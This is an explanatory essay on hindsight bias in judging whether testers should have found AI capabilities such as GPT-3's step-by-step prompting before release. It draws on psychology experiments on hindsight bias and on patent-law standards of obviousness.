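# Hindsight Bias in Judging Whether an AI Capability Could Have Been Found Before Release

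## Capabilities found after release, and the question they raise

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning it than one would have before. It can affect judgments about whether the people who tested a language model before its release should have noticed a capability that was discovered later. The best-known case concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Researchers and users later found that it did much better on many arithmetic and reasoning problems when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The technique seems obvious to anyone who already knows it, but it is harder to say whether it was obvious in 2020. The question matters because writers on AI safety cite the case as evidence that testing before release can miss a great deal.

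### Models, prompts and elicitation

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic operation is to predict how a text will continue. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, likens its initial training to autocomplete. The network takes in text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word. Training then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in similar contexts.

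A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. If the prompt is "The translation of 'cat' in French is", the most likely continuation is the translation, so the right prompt can make a model that predicts text translate. A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples of the task before the new case, while a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their few-shot prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of one task, usually thousands of them. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 and left that to future work.

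Such choices affect scores. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, all with the same weights. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, sampling, tools or fine-tuning. Sampling matters because a model usually picks its next word partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Tools are outside programs, such as a calculator, that the model can call.

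Step-by-step prompting elicits a capability through the prompt alone. Suppose a few-shot prompt includes a solved problem in which a kitchen has five boxes of 12 eggs, uses 17, and has 43 left. If a tester adds the working (5 × 12 = 60, and 60 − 17 = 43), a model that continues the pattern will write out its working on the next problem before it answers. Sometimes asking the model to "think step by step" is enough, without any examples.

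A prompt like that may uncover an ability or supply one. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. The difference matters little for decisions about release, since users get the result either way. A broad definition of "capability" therefore suits such decisions, covering any task that someone can get a model to do with any prompt, tool or added training.

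### What a failed test shows

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who began experimenting with GPT-3 through OpenAI's test program in June 2020, summed up the central difficulty by writing that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A failure shows only that one prompt, with particular settings, did not work on one attempt, and there are endless other prompts to try. Gwern compares this to giving an IQ test to a child, who is unlikely to do brilliantly by accident but can easily do badly, for instance because they dislike the examiner.

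Early results from GPT-3 gave the maxim some support. Its published score was below chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Gwern, better prompts raised the score above 70%. Arithmetic improved much more once users put commas into long numbers. GPT-3 translated French to English worse with the ten solved examples that Brown and colleagues supplied than with a zero-shot format that labeled one line "French" and the next "English", apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue.

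Bowman agrees that a failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, but he adds that a single success is also weak evidence that it has one, because the model may have memorized that example or someone may have picked it out for show. He also allows that some failures persist despite good-faith attempts to overcome them and reflect real weaknesses; his example, from 2023, is the handling of negation. A negative result is therefore some evidence that a model lacks a skill, and its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the skill. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing configuration. The audit cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected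 results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changing the model version did.

Rare harms add a statistical obstacle. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if the true rate of a harmful behavior is low enough, no series of clean tests on roughly current budgets can certify that the behavior is absent. Whether tests that adapt as they go would escape this limit is an open question. The theorem concerns behavior too rare for testers to see, whereas step-by-step prompting worked readily on many problems once someone asked in the right way.

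### The inability argument

Developers nevertheless use negative results to make inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe to release because testing shows that it cannot do a certain harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares this to being confident that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, in which case neither a lock nor the robber's good character matters. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) called this the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and observed that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly. Part of its appeal is that a model that cannot do harm needs fewer safeguards. Safeguards can restrict beneficial uses and slow deployment, a point that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes in explaining why developers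 test for dangerous capabilities.

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

To argue that a model is safe, a developer first has a red team, meaning testers who act as attackers, list the ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that any model capable of causing the harm should be able to do. The model fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer must also assume that fine-tuning brings out any ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as resourceful as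 the people who will use the model later.

Post-release discoveries undermine those assumptions. These are capabilities, or techniques that reveal them, that someone first demonstrates after outsiders can use the model. An outsider might prompt the model in a way the red team did not try, and so get it to do a task the red team had recorded as a failure. *Safety Cases* gives step-by-step prompting as an example of such a breakthrough, and says that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding (the arrangement of prompts, code and tools around a model) for a given task. Fine-tuning can reveal more of what a model can do, but it can still miss abilities, because the model may be able to do a task by a route that the demonstrations do not follow. For example, testers who fine-tuned a model on bare answers could miss an ability that appears only when the model writes out its working.

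A discovery does more damage to the safety argument when the developer left a smaller margin of safety, and a model that only just fails the dangerous task has no margin. *Safety Cases* recommends showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the task, so that an unforeseen gain would still leave it unable to do the dangerous one. GPT-2, the small predecessor of GPT-3, had such a margin for catastrophic harm.

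OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this line and accepts that tests give a lower bound, but objects that the whole point of running them is to find an upper one. The objection is fair. A developer who wants to justify a release on the grounds that the model lacks a capability needs an upper bound, and can get from the lower bound to an upper one only by judging how well the testers searched.

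### The inference from step-by-step prompting

GPT-3 is the standard example of a search that missed a capability. Bowman, who worked at New York University and the AI developer Anthropic, writes that people discovered its capacity for step-by-step reasoning only several months after its broad public deployment. He concludes from this and similar surprises that developers have limited awareness of what a model can do when they decide whether to deploy it, and that no known procedure can rule out such surprises. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a public note last updated in January 2024, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that made the technique famous. He infers that reliably evaluating models' capabilities before release may not be possible.

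The two intervals differ because Matuschak counts from a publication and Bowman counts from broad public access. We can't tell from either interval when someone first discovered step-by-step prompting. A technique can circulate among users before anyone writes a paper about it, and Bowman cites a collection of earlier, unpublished reports in a footnote. The dated history of the technique therefore needs to be examined separately.

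Even with the dates settled, the fact that developers did not find a capability does not show that testing would have missed it. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets to measure how well a very large model picks up tasks from a few examples. They were not searching exhaustively for hidden abilities, so the fact that they did not report an ability is poor evidence of what such a search would have found.

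Filling that gap requires judging whether the discovery was findable, meaning that a stated searcher, with a stated budget and the knowledge available at release, would probably have made it. Suppose that five engineers with a month to work, reading the papers and forum posts of the day, would probably have found step-by-step prompting. Then GPT-3 was tested too little, and the remedy is more testing. Goemans and colleagues describe this as repeated rounds of work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which ideally stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. If the engineers would probably have missed it, GPT-3 shows that diligent testers can overlook something large, and a developer has to rely on wide margins, monitoring after release and the power to withdraw the model. Nobody effectively has that power once copies of an open-source model are in circulation.

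Gwern's maxim and Bowman's point that no procedure rules out every surprise both hold whether or not the GPT-3 discovery could have been made before release. But a regulator or developer can't use either to judge how much confidence a careful negative result deserves. The GPT-3 case could help them judge that, but only after someone has worked out whether the discovery could have been made before release.

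### Two ways to get it wrong

People who already know about a capability are badly placed to judge whether it could have been found before release. Someone who has just read the solution to a crossword clue often cannot see what was hard about it. A tester in 2020 faced an enormous number of possible short phrases, with nothing to mark out "think step by step". A critic of OpenAI who already knows the phrase can observe that it is only four words long and conclude that any competent tester would have tried it. Psychologists have measured this effect in experiments.

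The opposite error, claiming that nobody could have known when the evidence was available, is just as common. A homeowner whose cellar has flooded might tell the insurer this despite having an unread surveyor's report that warned of flooding. The claim sounds modest and reasonable, and it is convenient for the person responsible. A developer can make the same claim about a technique that users had already posted on a public forum.

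Both errors distort how people see testing as well as how they judge the testers. Blaming the testers too harshly assumes that any competent tester would have found the ability. If so, competent testers will presumably find the next one, which makes arguments that a model lacks an ability look sounder than they are. Excusing the testers too easily makes testing look hopeless and gives developers a reason to search less.

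Working in a particular order offers some protection against both. The first step has to be setting the standard, meaning who is searching, with what budget and what knowledge, because a judge who sets it after seeing the evidence will tend to choose one that supports a verdict already reached. The second step is to check the dated record of papers, posts and demonstrations for a precursor, an earlier work that contains the technique or a recognizable part of it. The third is to count the ideas that looked equally promising at the time and led nowhere, since a trick is far easier to find among ten candidates than among ten thousand. The last is to put the question to judges, human or machine, who do not know which idea worked.

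## What knowing the answer does to judgment

Psychologists measure hindsight bias by giving the same case to two groups. The hindsight group learns how the case turned out and the foresight group does not. The size of the bias is the difference between their average answers:

Hindsight bias = mean judged probability with the outcome known − mean judged probability without it

The comparison is necessary because nobody can detect the bias from a single verdict. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, argues that the court probably expected the group to have known more than it did. That may well be right, but no court heard the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake, so nobody can say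 how much that knowledge affected the verdict. Nor can anyone say how much knowing about step-by-step prompting affects a critic's judgment that OpenAI should have found it in GPT-3. Experiments can show how people in the critic's position tend to err, and by roughly how much.

### The first experiments

The design comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought well in their own mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. Twenty students read only the passage and gave four possible outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%. Four other groups of twenty read the same passage with an extra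 sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact. The stated outcome was different for each group, so three of the four groups read something false.

| Outcome | Foresight group | Group that read that this outcome occurred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
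| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

For the British victory, the bias is 57.2 − 33.8 = 23.4 percentage points, the largest gap Fischhoff found. He also used a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons he made, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who were not, by 10.8 points on average and by only 3.6 in one case.

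An outcome is evidence, so someone who has seen several similar wars should revise their estimate after hearing how another one ended. Fischhoff accepted that some revision of this kind could be legitimate, but his next two experiments largely answered the objection that the students were just revising sensibly. In one, 80 students read a passage that included an outcome and had to answer as if they hadn't known it, which should exclude legitimate learning from their answers. The stated outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the original 10.8.

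In the other experiment, 94 students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The average guess of the probability these other students had given an outcome was 8.7 points higher among participants who had read that outcome than among those who had not. An auditor has much the same task, which is to estimate what somebody else could have seen at the time.

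The Gurkha war is the most familiar example from this work, but it is not wholly reliable. Students who tried to set aside the news of a British victory gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the foresight group's 29.4%. Fischhoff saw no reason for this weak result except chance. Each group had fewer than two dozen people, so single comparisons can vary a lot, and the averages deserve more weight than any one episode.

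Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who knew no outcome rated it 4.28. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who similarly observed of the warnings before Pearl Harbor that relevant signals are much easier to tell from the rest after the event. A 2020 forum post in which someone guides a model through a sum may look like an obvious signal to a reader who knows what came later, but at the time it was one post among many.

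Fischhoff suggested that people fit the outcome into everything else they know about a case so quickly that they do not notice doing it. He compared this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. The comparison suits a search for prompts well, because most of a tester's difficulty comes from trying prompts that do not work.

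### Judging research findings

Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) examines judgments about research results, which are closer to a discovery about a language model than wars and riots are. It disputes observers' claims that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Everyone read how researchers had set up a study. The hindsight group then saw the result, while the foresight group considered the same result as a hypothetical. The hindsight group found the result less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it again. Both groups reasoned from the same result, whether real or hypothetical, so it should have given them about equally strong evidence about a repeat.

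An explanation makes a finding seem even more obvious. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Some saw a study's actual result and others saw its opposite, with or without an explanation. People rated the results as more obvious when they came with an explanation. A critic of GPT-3's testers nearly always has an explanation too, which is that writing out the intermediate steps lets the model use them, much as a pupil who shows the working makes fewer mistakes. The explanation may be correct, but someone who has just heard it will find it hard to judge how obvious the technique was without it.

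Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated both lines of work with much larger samples in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*. They expressed the bias as d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average d was 0.60 in the experiment where people tried to respond as if they did not know the answer (890 participants) and 0.40 in the experiment on research findings (608 participants). If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that the average person who knows the result gives a higher answer than about 66% of those who do not, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

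*Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. The combined effect across all its comparisons was only d = 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists another failed replication by Pinto (2024), but the two projects may share data, since both also examined depressive symptoms. For the experiment on research findings, FORRT lists only the successful replication by Chen and colleagues.

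Two meta-analyses fall between these extremes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a small average effect, a correlation of about 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) reported an average d of about 0.39. It seems reasonable to expect a modest bias in the typical judge, well short of the 23 points in the Gurkha example, and none in some judges. Even in Fischhoff's first experiment, nearly 30% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability no higher than the foresight group's average.

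### Inventions and accidents

A modest shift in estimated probability can still reverse a verdict. Suppose "findable" requires a probability above 50%, and an auditor who did not know about a discovery would have put its chances at 45%. Fischhoff's average shift of 10.8 points would raise that estimate to about 56%, and the auditor would judge the testers negligent instead of excusable.

Experiments with mock jurors show that knowing the outcome can change judgments of negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), described a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of the people who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution was necessary. Among those told that the city had gone without it and that a flood had followed, more than half found the city negligent. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs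 (2012), cites this as one of several studies in which knowing the outcome made jurors more punitive.

In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Gregory Mandel tested how knowing the answer affects judgments about inventions. Participants read about an inventor with a practical problem, such as how to teach people to throw different baseball pitches, and judged whether a solution would have been obvious, as patent law requires jurors to do. About a quarter of those who hadn't seen the invention thought so, compared with about three quarters of those who had seen it (a ball marked with finger positions). Of these experiments, this one most resembles the dispute over GPT-3, since both concern whether someone would have thought of an idea. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because people who saw the marked ball learned that a simple solution existed, which is relevant to how hard it was to find. A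 critic who has seen the four-word prompt has learned something similar about GPT-3.

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge an AI capability, so applying them to language models is an extrapolation. The error probably has the same direction there, since the same tendency appears with wars, therapy, research findings and floods. Its size is harder to transfer, because Fischhoff's students chose among four outcomes printed on the page, whereas a tester in 2020 had no list that included step-by-step prompting. An auditor therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting 10 points from an estimate.

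### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it. Some experiments have separated the three, but Roese and Vohs call the evidence for the division sparse.

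Knowing the outcome can distort people's memories of what they predicted. This affects an auditor who made no forecast only through the people they interview. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Similarly, an engineer who says years later that the team always suspected GPT-3 could reason may be sincere but mistaken, so a note written in June 2020 is better evidence.

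People can also remember a discovery as earlier than it was. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome while a short sequence of events unfolded, then tried to reproduce their estimates. They recalled the pattern well, including how fast their confidence had grown, but remembered reaching each level of confidence earlier than they had. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so the finding may not apply to the history of a technique. Still, a user who remembers that "everyone knew" about step-by-step prompting by the summer of 2020 could be right about the order of events but wrong about the dates by some months. Other studies that Roese and Vohs review found that the bias grows with the time between an event and the judgment.

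Foreseeability matters most to the auditor, who has to decide whether the testers could have anticipated the discovery. A sense of inevitability makes that decision harder, because someone who thinks step-by-step prompting was bound to be discovered will struggle to believe that a month of careful testing would have missed it. But if thousands of people are trying prompts, it can be nearly certain that one of them will find the technique within a year and still unlikely that a particular team of five will.

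Motives also affect how foreseeable an outcome seems, and they push insiders and outsiders in opposite directions. Studies disagree about whether bad outcomes strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. One explanation from Roese and Vohs is that people who felt in control of a situation protect their self-esteem by saying they could never have seen the result coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. Since a developer's staff are the people in control and most critics are bystanders, an auditor should expect the staff to excuse too much and the critics to blame too much, even when both are honest.

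The bias can also affect later decisions. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment on horse races by Petrocelli and Sherman (2010), in which people led into hindsight bias became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate how surprising the past was test their own rules for predicting events only very weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

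### When the bias grows, shrinks or reverses

Fischhoff's results suggest that a very surprising outcome does not protect people from hindsight bias, even though they can remember being surprised. He converted the average probabilities into odds and found that stating an outcome roughly doubled its odds, with the largest proportional increases for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. Later work, as Roese and Vohs summarize it, suggests that a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find a coherent explanation for it. If they find none, the outcome may still feel unpredictable.

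Hindsight bias should be strong for step-by-step prompting, which was a surprise but is easy to explain afterward. But an odd phrase that improves a model's answers for no known reason may still seem bizarre years later, and an auditor could wrongly take that as proof that nobody would have found it. Testers can find such a phrase by trying many phrases, without understanding why one of them works.

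An explanation that is easy to take in can increase hindsight bias. Roese and colleagues (2006) presented road accidents either through computer animation or through text and diagrams, and the animation more than doubled the bias. The usual demonstration of step-by-step prompting, which shows a bare question failing next to a worked example that succeeds, is similarly clear. Although it teaches the technique well, showing it to people before asking who should have found the technique would probably increase their hindsight bias.

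Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that experts showed a smaller bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise helps depends on feedback. In one study that they consider well designed, Gray, Beilock and Carr (2007) had baseball players predict where each ball would land in a batting simulator, see the result and then recall their prediction. Across dozens of swings, experts misremembered less than novices. Weather forecasters also get frequent, clear feedback, but political experts do not. People who test language models seem closer to the political experts, because they may wait a year to hear about an ability they missed, and may never hear about others.

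Experts may even be worse at judging foreseeability. Their knowledge makes an outcome easy to explain, and they may mistake that ease for evidence that the outcome was predictable. Roese and Vohs offer this only as a hypothesis. If it is right, a panel of prompting specialists could accurately remember what they thought in 2020 but be too harsh on testers who thought of less.

### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. When Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average bias was 9.2 points instead of 10.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kamin and Rachlinski warned some of their mock jurors about hindsight and saw practically no improvement, and Mandel found that instructions to jurors did not solve the problem. Promising to avoid hindsight at the start of an audit therefore probably does little to prevent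 it.

A better remedy is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave clinicians a patient's symptoms, several competing diagnoses and the correct answer. Clinicians who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias about research findings also shrank, but did not disappear, when people explained how the study could have produced the opposite result.

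The same remedy may have worked by accident in two experiments by Munnich and colleagues, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students. The experiments used four published findings, such as a link between early television viewing and language delay. One group did not know the results, another did, and a third also received an explanation. All three groups then had to explain how the study could have come out differently. The researchers had expected clear hindsight bias and found very little. Among the students, those given both the result and an explanation were on average slightly more surprised than those given neither, but these differences were not significant.

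Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the alternative removed the bias. They can't confirm this because they had no comparison group that skipped that step. The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 60 people, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues measured. Also, the people who did not know the results had first explained why the actual result might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them too.

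Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna and colleagues (2002) returned to the Gurkha war and asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how it might have ended differently. Listing two made a different outcome seem more likely, but trying to list ten made it seem less likely, apparently because people found the task hard and took that as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three. For the GPT-3 case, an auditor might name two other ideas that looked promising in mid-2020 and describe how a competent team could have spent its month on them.

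Roese and Vohs report that imagining a different outcome increases hindsight bias when the thought also supplies a neat explanation of the actual one, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won." Critics of model testing tend to make the same kind of claim, such as that the testers would have found the ability if they had only included some worked examples. This may be true, but repeating it makes the omission look more glaring without providing any evidence that the testers had reason to try worked examples.

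Keeping the answer from the judge avoids these difficulties, though perhaps not entirely. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes an experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which people estimated quantities and later tried to recall their estimates. Their recalled estimates shifted toward the true values even when they had learned only the values of other, related items. If this effect holds more widely, a judge who has never heard of the GPT-3 discovery may still be affected by having used later models that routinely write out their reasoning.

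## Deciding what "findable" means before looking

People who know about a discovery can't forget it, but they can decide what they are asking before they look at the record. "Should OpenAI have found step-by-step prompting?" could mean several questions with different answers. A critic who reads the old forum posts first can switch between them, asking whether the public could have found it when an early post turns up, and whether a small team could have when none does. If the critic writes down the standard first, other people can check the verdict against it.

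### Six things to write down

The table shows one way of filling in the entries for GPT-3. The figures are illustrations, and another auditor could defend different ones.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Solving arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
| Model | The largest version of GPT-3, without fine-tuning |
| Release date | June 2020, when outsiders could use the model through OpenAI's test program |
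| Searcher | Five of the developer's engineers, who have read the papers and public forums of the day |
| Budget | One month of full-time work, with as many queries as they like |
| Result that counts | A prompt that raises the score on 200 problems from 20% to at least 40%, and does so again on 200 new problems |

A good entry for the capability names the task and leaves out the technique. If the entry just says "reasoning", almost any earlier success with a language model will look like a precursor. Wording like "solving problems when told to think step by step" reveals the technique and excludes precursors that used other words.

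The last entry has to allow for luck. Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems on average, whatever the prompt. Someone who tries a thousand prompts on the same 200 problems should expect the luckiest one to score about 29%. With a low threshold, that would count as a discovery, so the example uses a higher one and requires a repeat on new problems. But a threshold can also be too high. Testers who ignored a doubled score have missed something, even if the result was too rough to publish.

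### Why the release date matters

Suppose a developer releases a model in March, a user posts a trick for it in May, and a paper makes the trick famous the following January. An auditor who uses January as the cutoff will treat the May post as a precursor and blame the testers for missing something nobody had written when they finished work. The auditor may also judge how hard the trick was to find by the ten months from March to January, although a user found it in two. An auditor who uses March as the cutoff will recognize that the testers could not have read the May post, but can still use it as evidence of how quickly someone could find the trick.

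For GPT-3, almost all of the 19 months that Matuschak counted came after release, too late to inform any earlier testing.

Many models are released in stages, first to a few outsiders and later to the general public. If the early users post a trick, it counts as a post-release discovery when the auditor is judging the first release decision, but as available evidence when the auditor is judging the second. The auditor can defensibly judge either decision, as long as they choose which one in advance.

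### The searcher and the budget

A simple formula shows how much better a crowd's chances are than a single team's. If each person has the same chance p of finding it within a month, and n people search independently, then:

Chance that at least one of them finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, five engineers have a 4.9% chance of finding the capability, and a thousand users are almost certain to find it. A team would need 69 people to pass 50%. The formula probably overstates the chances of large groups, because real searchers read the same forums and share the same habits, but a crowd is still much more likely to succeed than a team.

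The searcher to imagine depends on the purpose of the verdict. Someone judging whether a developer's staff did their job should imagine a team like theirs. For an inability argument, the searcher should be the public, because the argument depends on the red team being about as resourceful as the eventual users. If the verdict is about an outside evaluator who had a week of access and could not fine-tune the model, the imagined searcher should have the same limits.

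The entry should also list the searcher's tools. epi Information's *Generative AI and the problem solution approach* discusses whether patent law should assume that its imaginary expert consults language models when looking for a solution. An auditor must make the same choice. A team that can use a model to propose and try thousands of prompts has a much larger effective budget than one that writes them by hand. Judging a 2020 team as if it had such help would be another form of hindsight.

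### How patent law judges obviousness

The most developed practice for this problem comes from patent law, which denies a patent to an invention that would have been obvious at the time. In 1851 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, calling the change the work of a skillful mechanic, not an inventor. Congress wrote the requirement that inventions not be obvious into the Patent Act of 1952, and the Court explained how to apply it in *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966).

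Under *Graham*, a judge first establishes the prior art, roughly what the public already had on the relevant date, such as earlier patents, publications and products in use. The judge then works out how the invention differs from the prior art and how skilled an ordinary practitioner in the field was, and decides whether the invention would have been obvious to such a person. Evidence about the invention's history can also help, including commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and failed attempts by others.

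The ordinary practitioner, or "person skilled in the art", is imaginary. The European Patent Office (EPO) tells its examiners in *Person skilled in the art* that this person has average knowledge and ability, has access to all the prior art and can do the field's routine experiments. Examiners may imagine a research team instead where that is more realistic.

A companion case to *Graham* shows how the Supreme Court weighed such evidence against an earlier invention. Cook Chemical held a patent on a sprayer for insecticide bottles with a cap that prevented leaks during shipping. The industry had wanted such a device for years, a rival, Calmar, had tried and failed to make a good one, and Cook's version sold well. Two lower courts upheld the patent, but the Supreme Court struck it down because Livingstone's 1953 patent already showed a very similar seal on caps for pouring spouts.

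The *Graham* opinion rejects three of Cook's defenses on grounds that matter for AI testing. The Court called failed attempts from before 1953 "wholly irrelevant" because the people who made them did not have Livingstone's seal to copy. It also dismissed the fact that nobody in the industry seemed to have looked up his patent, because it considered a patent search a normal first step in well-organized research. Cook also argued that pouring spouts were a different field from sprayers. The Court answered that the industry's problem had been how to close a container, and that the insecticide made no difference.

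### Obvious to try

The appeals court that hears US patent cases later adopted a stricter test for obviousness, under which a combination of known parts was obvious only if something had taught, suggested or motivated it. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *KSR v Teleflex* (2007), the test was largely meant to combat hindsight bias, but critics asked whether it let too many patents through.

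The Supreme Court loosened the test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The disputed patent combined an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, Asano, described a suitable pedal, and other patents explained where to put a sensor. The appeals court had sided with the patent holder, partly because Asano's inventor was solving a different problem. The Supreme Court found that reasoning too narrow and described the skilled person as someone "of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

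The Court also accepted that an idea can be obvious because it was obvious to try, provided people had a reason to solve the problem and there were "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions". This argument works poorly when the options are endless or the results are unpredictable. The Court added that a combination isn't proven obvious just because each part was already known, since nearly all inventions build on known parts. In an earlier case, it upheld a patent on a battery made from familiar materials because the prior art contained warnings against the kind of electrodes the inventor chose.

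The Court told judges to be aware of hindsight distortion but refused to let a rigid rule keep them from using common sense. Awareness is weak protection if jurors behave as they did in Mandel's experiments, where instructions did not solve the problem. But the rigid rule, which required a written suggestion, also led to errors. Practitioners often don't write down what everyone in their field finds obvious, so a judge who insists on a written suggestion will call some obvious ideas inventive. An auditor who demands a published precursor before criticizing testers would make the same mistake.

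### Would, not merely could

The European Patent Office's (EPO) *Could-would approach* tells examiners to consider whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention because the prior art gave a reason to expect some improvement, not just whether the person could have. An implicit hint is enough. A solution that takes several steps is still obvious if each step follows from the last. This wording comes from the 2025 edition of the EPO's guidelines. *EPO guidelines for examination*, by the patent attorney firm Murgitroyd, covers the changes in the 2026 edition.

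Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have typed "think step by step", but they could also have typed any other four words, so it is more useful to ask whether a tester had some reason to type those. Similarly, under EPO case law, an invention that was theoretically possible is obvious only if a pointer in the prior art would have prompted the skilled person to make it.

At Europe's newer Unified Patent Court, a solution is obvious if the skilled person would take the next step either because of a pointer or "as a matter of routine", according to Managing IP's *Inventive step at the UPC*. The Court of Appeal set out this approach in two decisions of November 2025, and Mondaq's *EPO vs UPC inventive step* compares it with the EPO's approach. In AI testing, a routine step might be adding a few solved examples to a prompt. If testers at the time did that with every model, nobody needs to find a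 forum post recommending it for the model in question.

The EPO's *Ex post facto analysis* also warns examiners that it is often possible to show afterward how a series of easy steps leads to an invention, and that the documents that seem to suggest those steps come from a search by someone who already knew the invention. An auditor who searches a 2020 forum for "step by step" also knows what to look for, so finding a post proves that it existed but not that a tester would have noticed it.

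### What carries over to AI testing

An auditor can apply much of this directly by fixing a date, describing an ordinary team, collecting what was public and asking whether the team would have taken the remaining step. The sprayer case suggests defining the field by the problem, so that a method for getting one kind of model to write out its intermediate steps may count as prior art for another kind. It also suggests that failures from before a necessary ingredient existed are weak evidence that a capability was hard to find. If a trick works only on very large models, its failure on small ones doesn't show that it would have been hard to find on a large one, although it might have discouraged people from trying.

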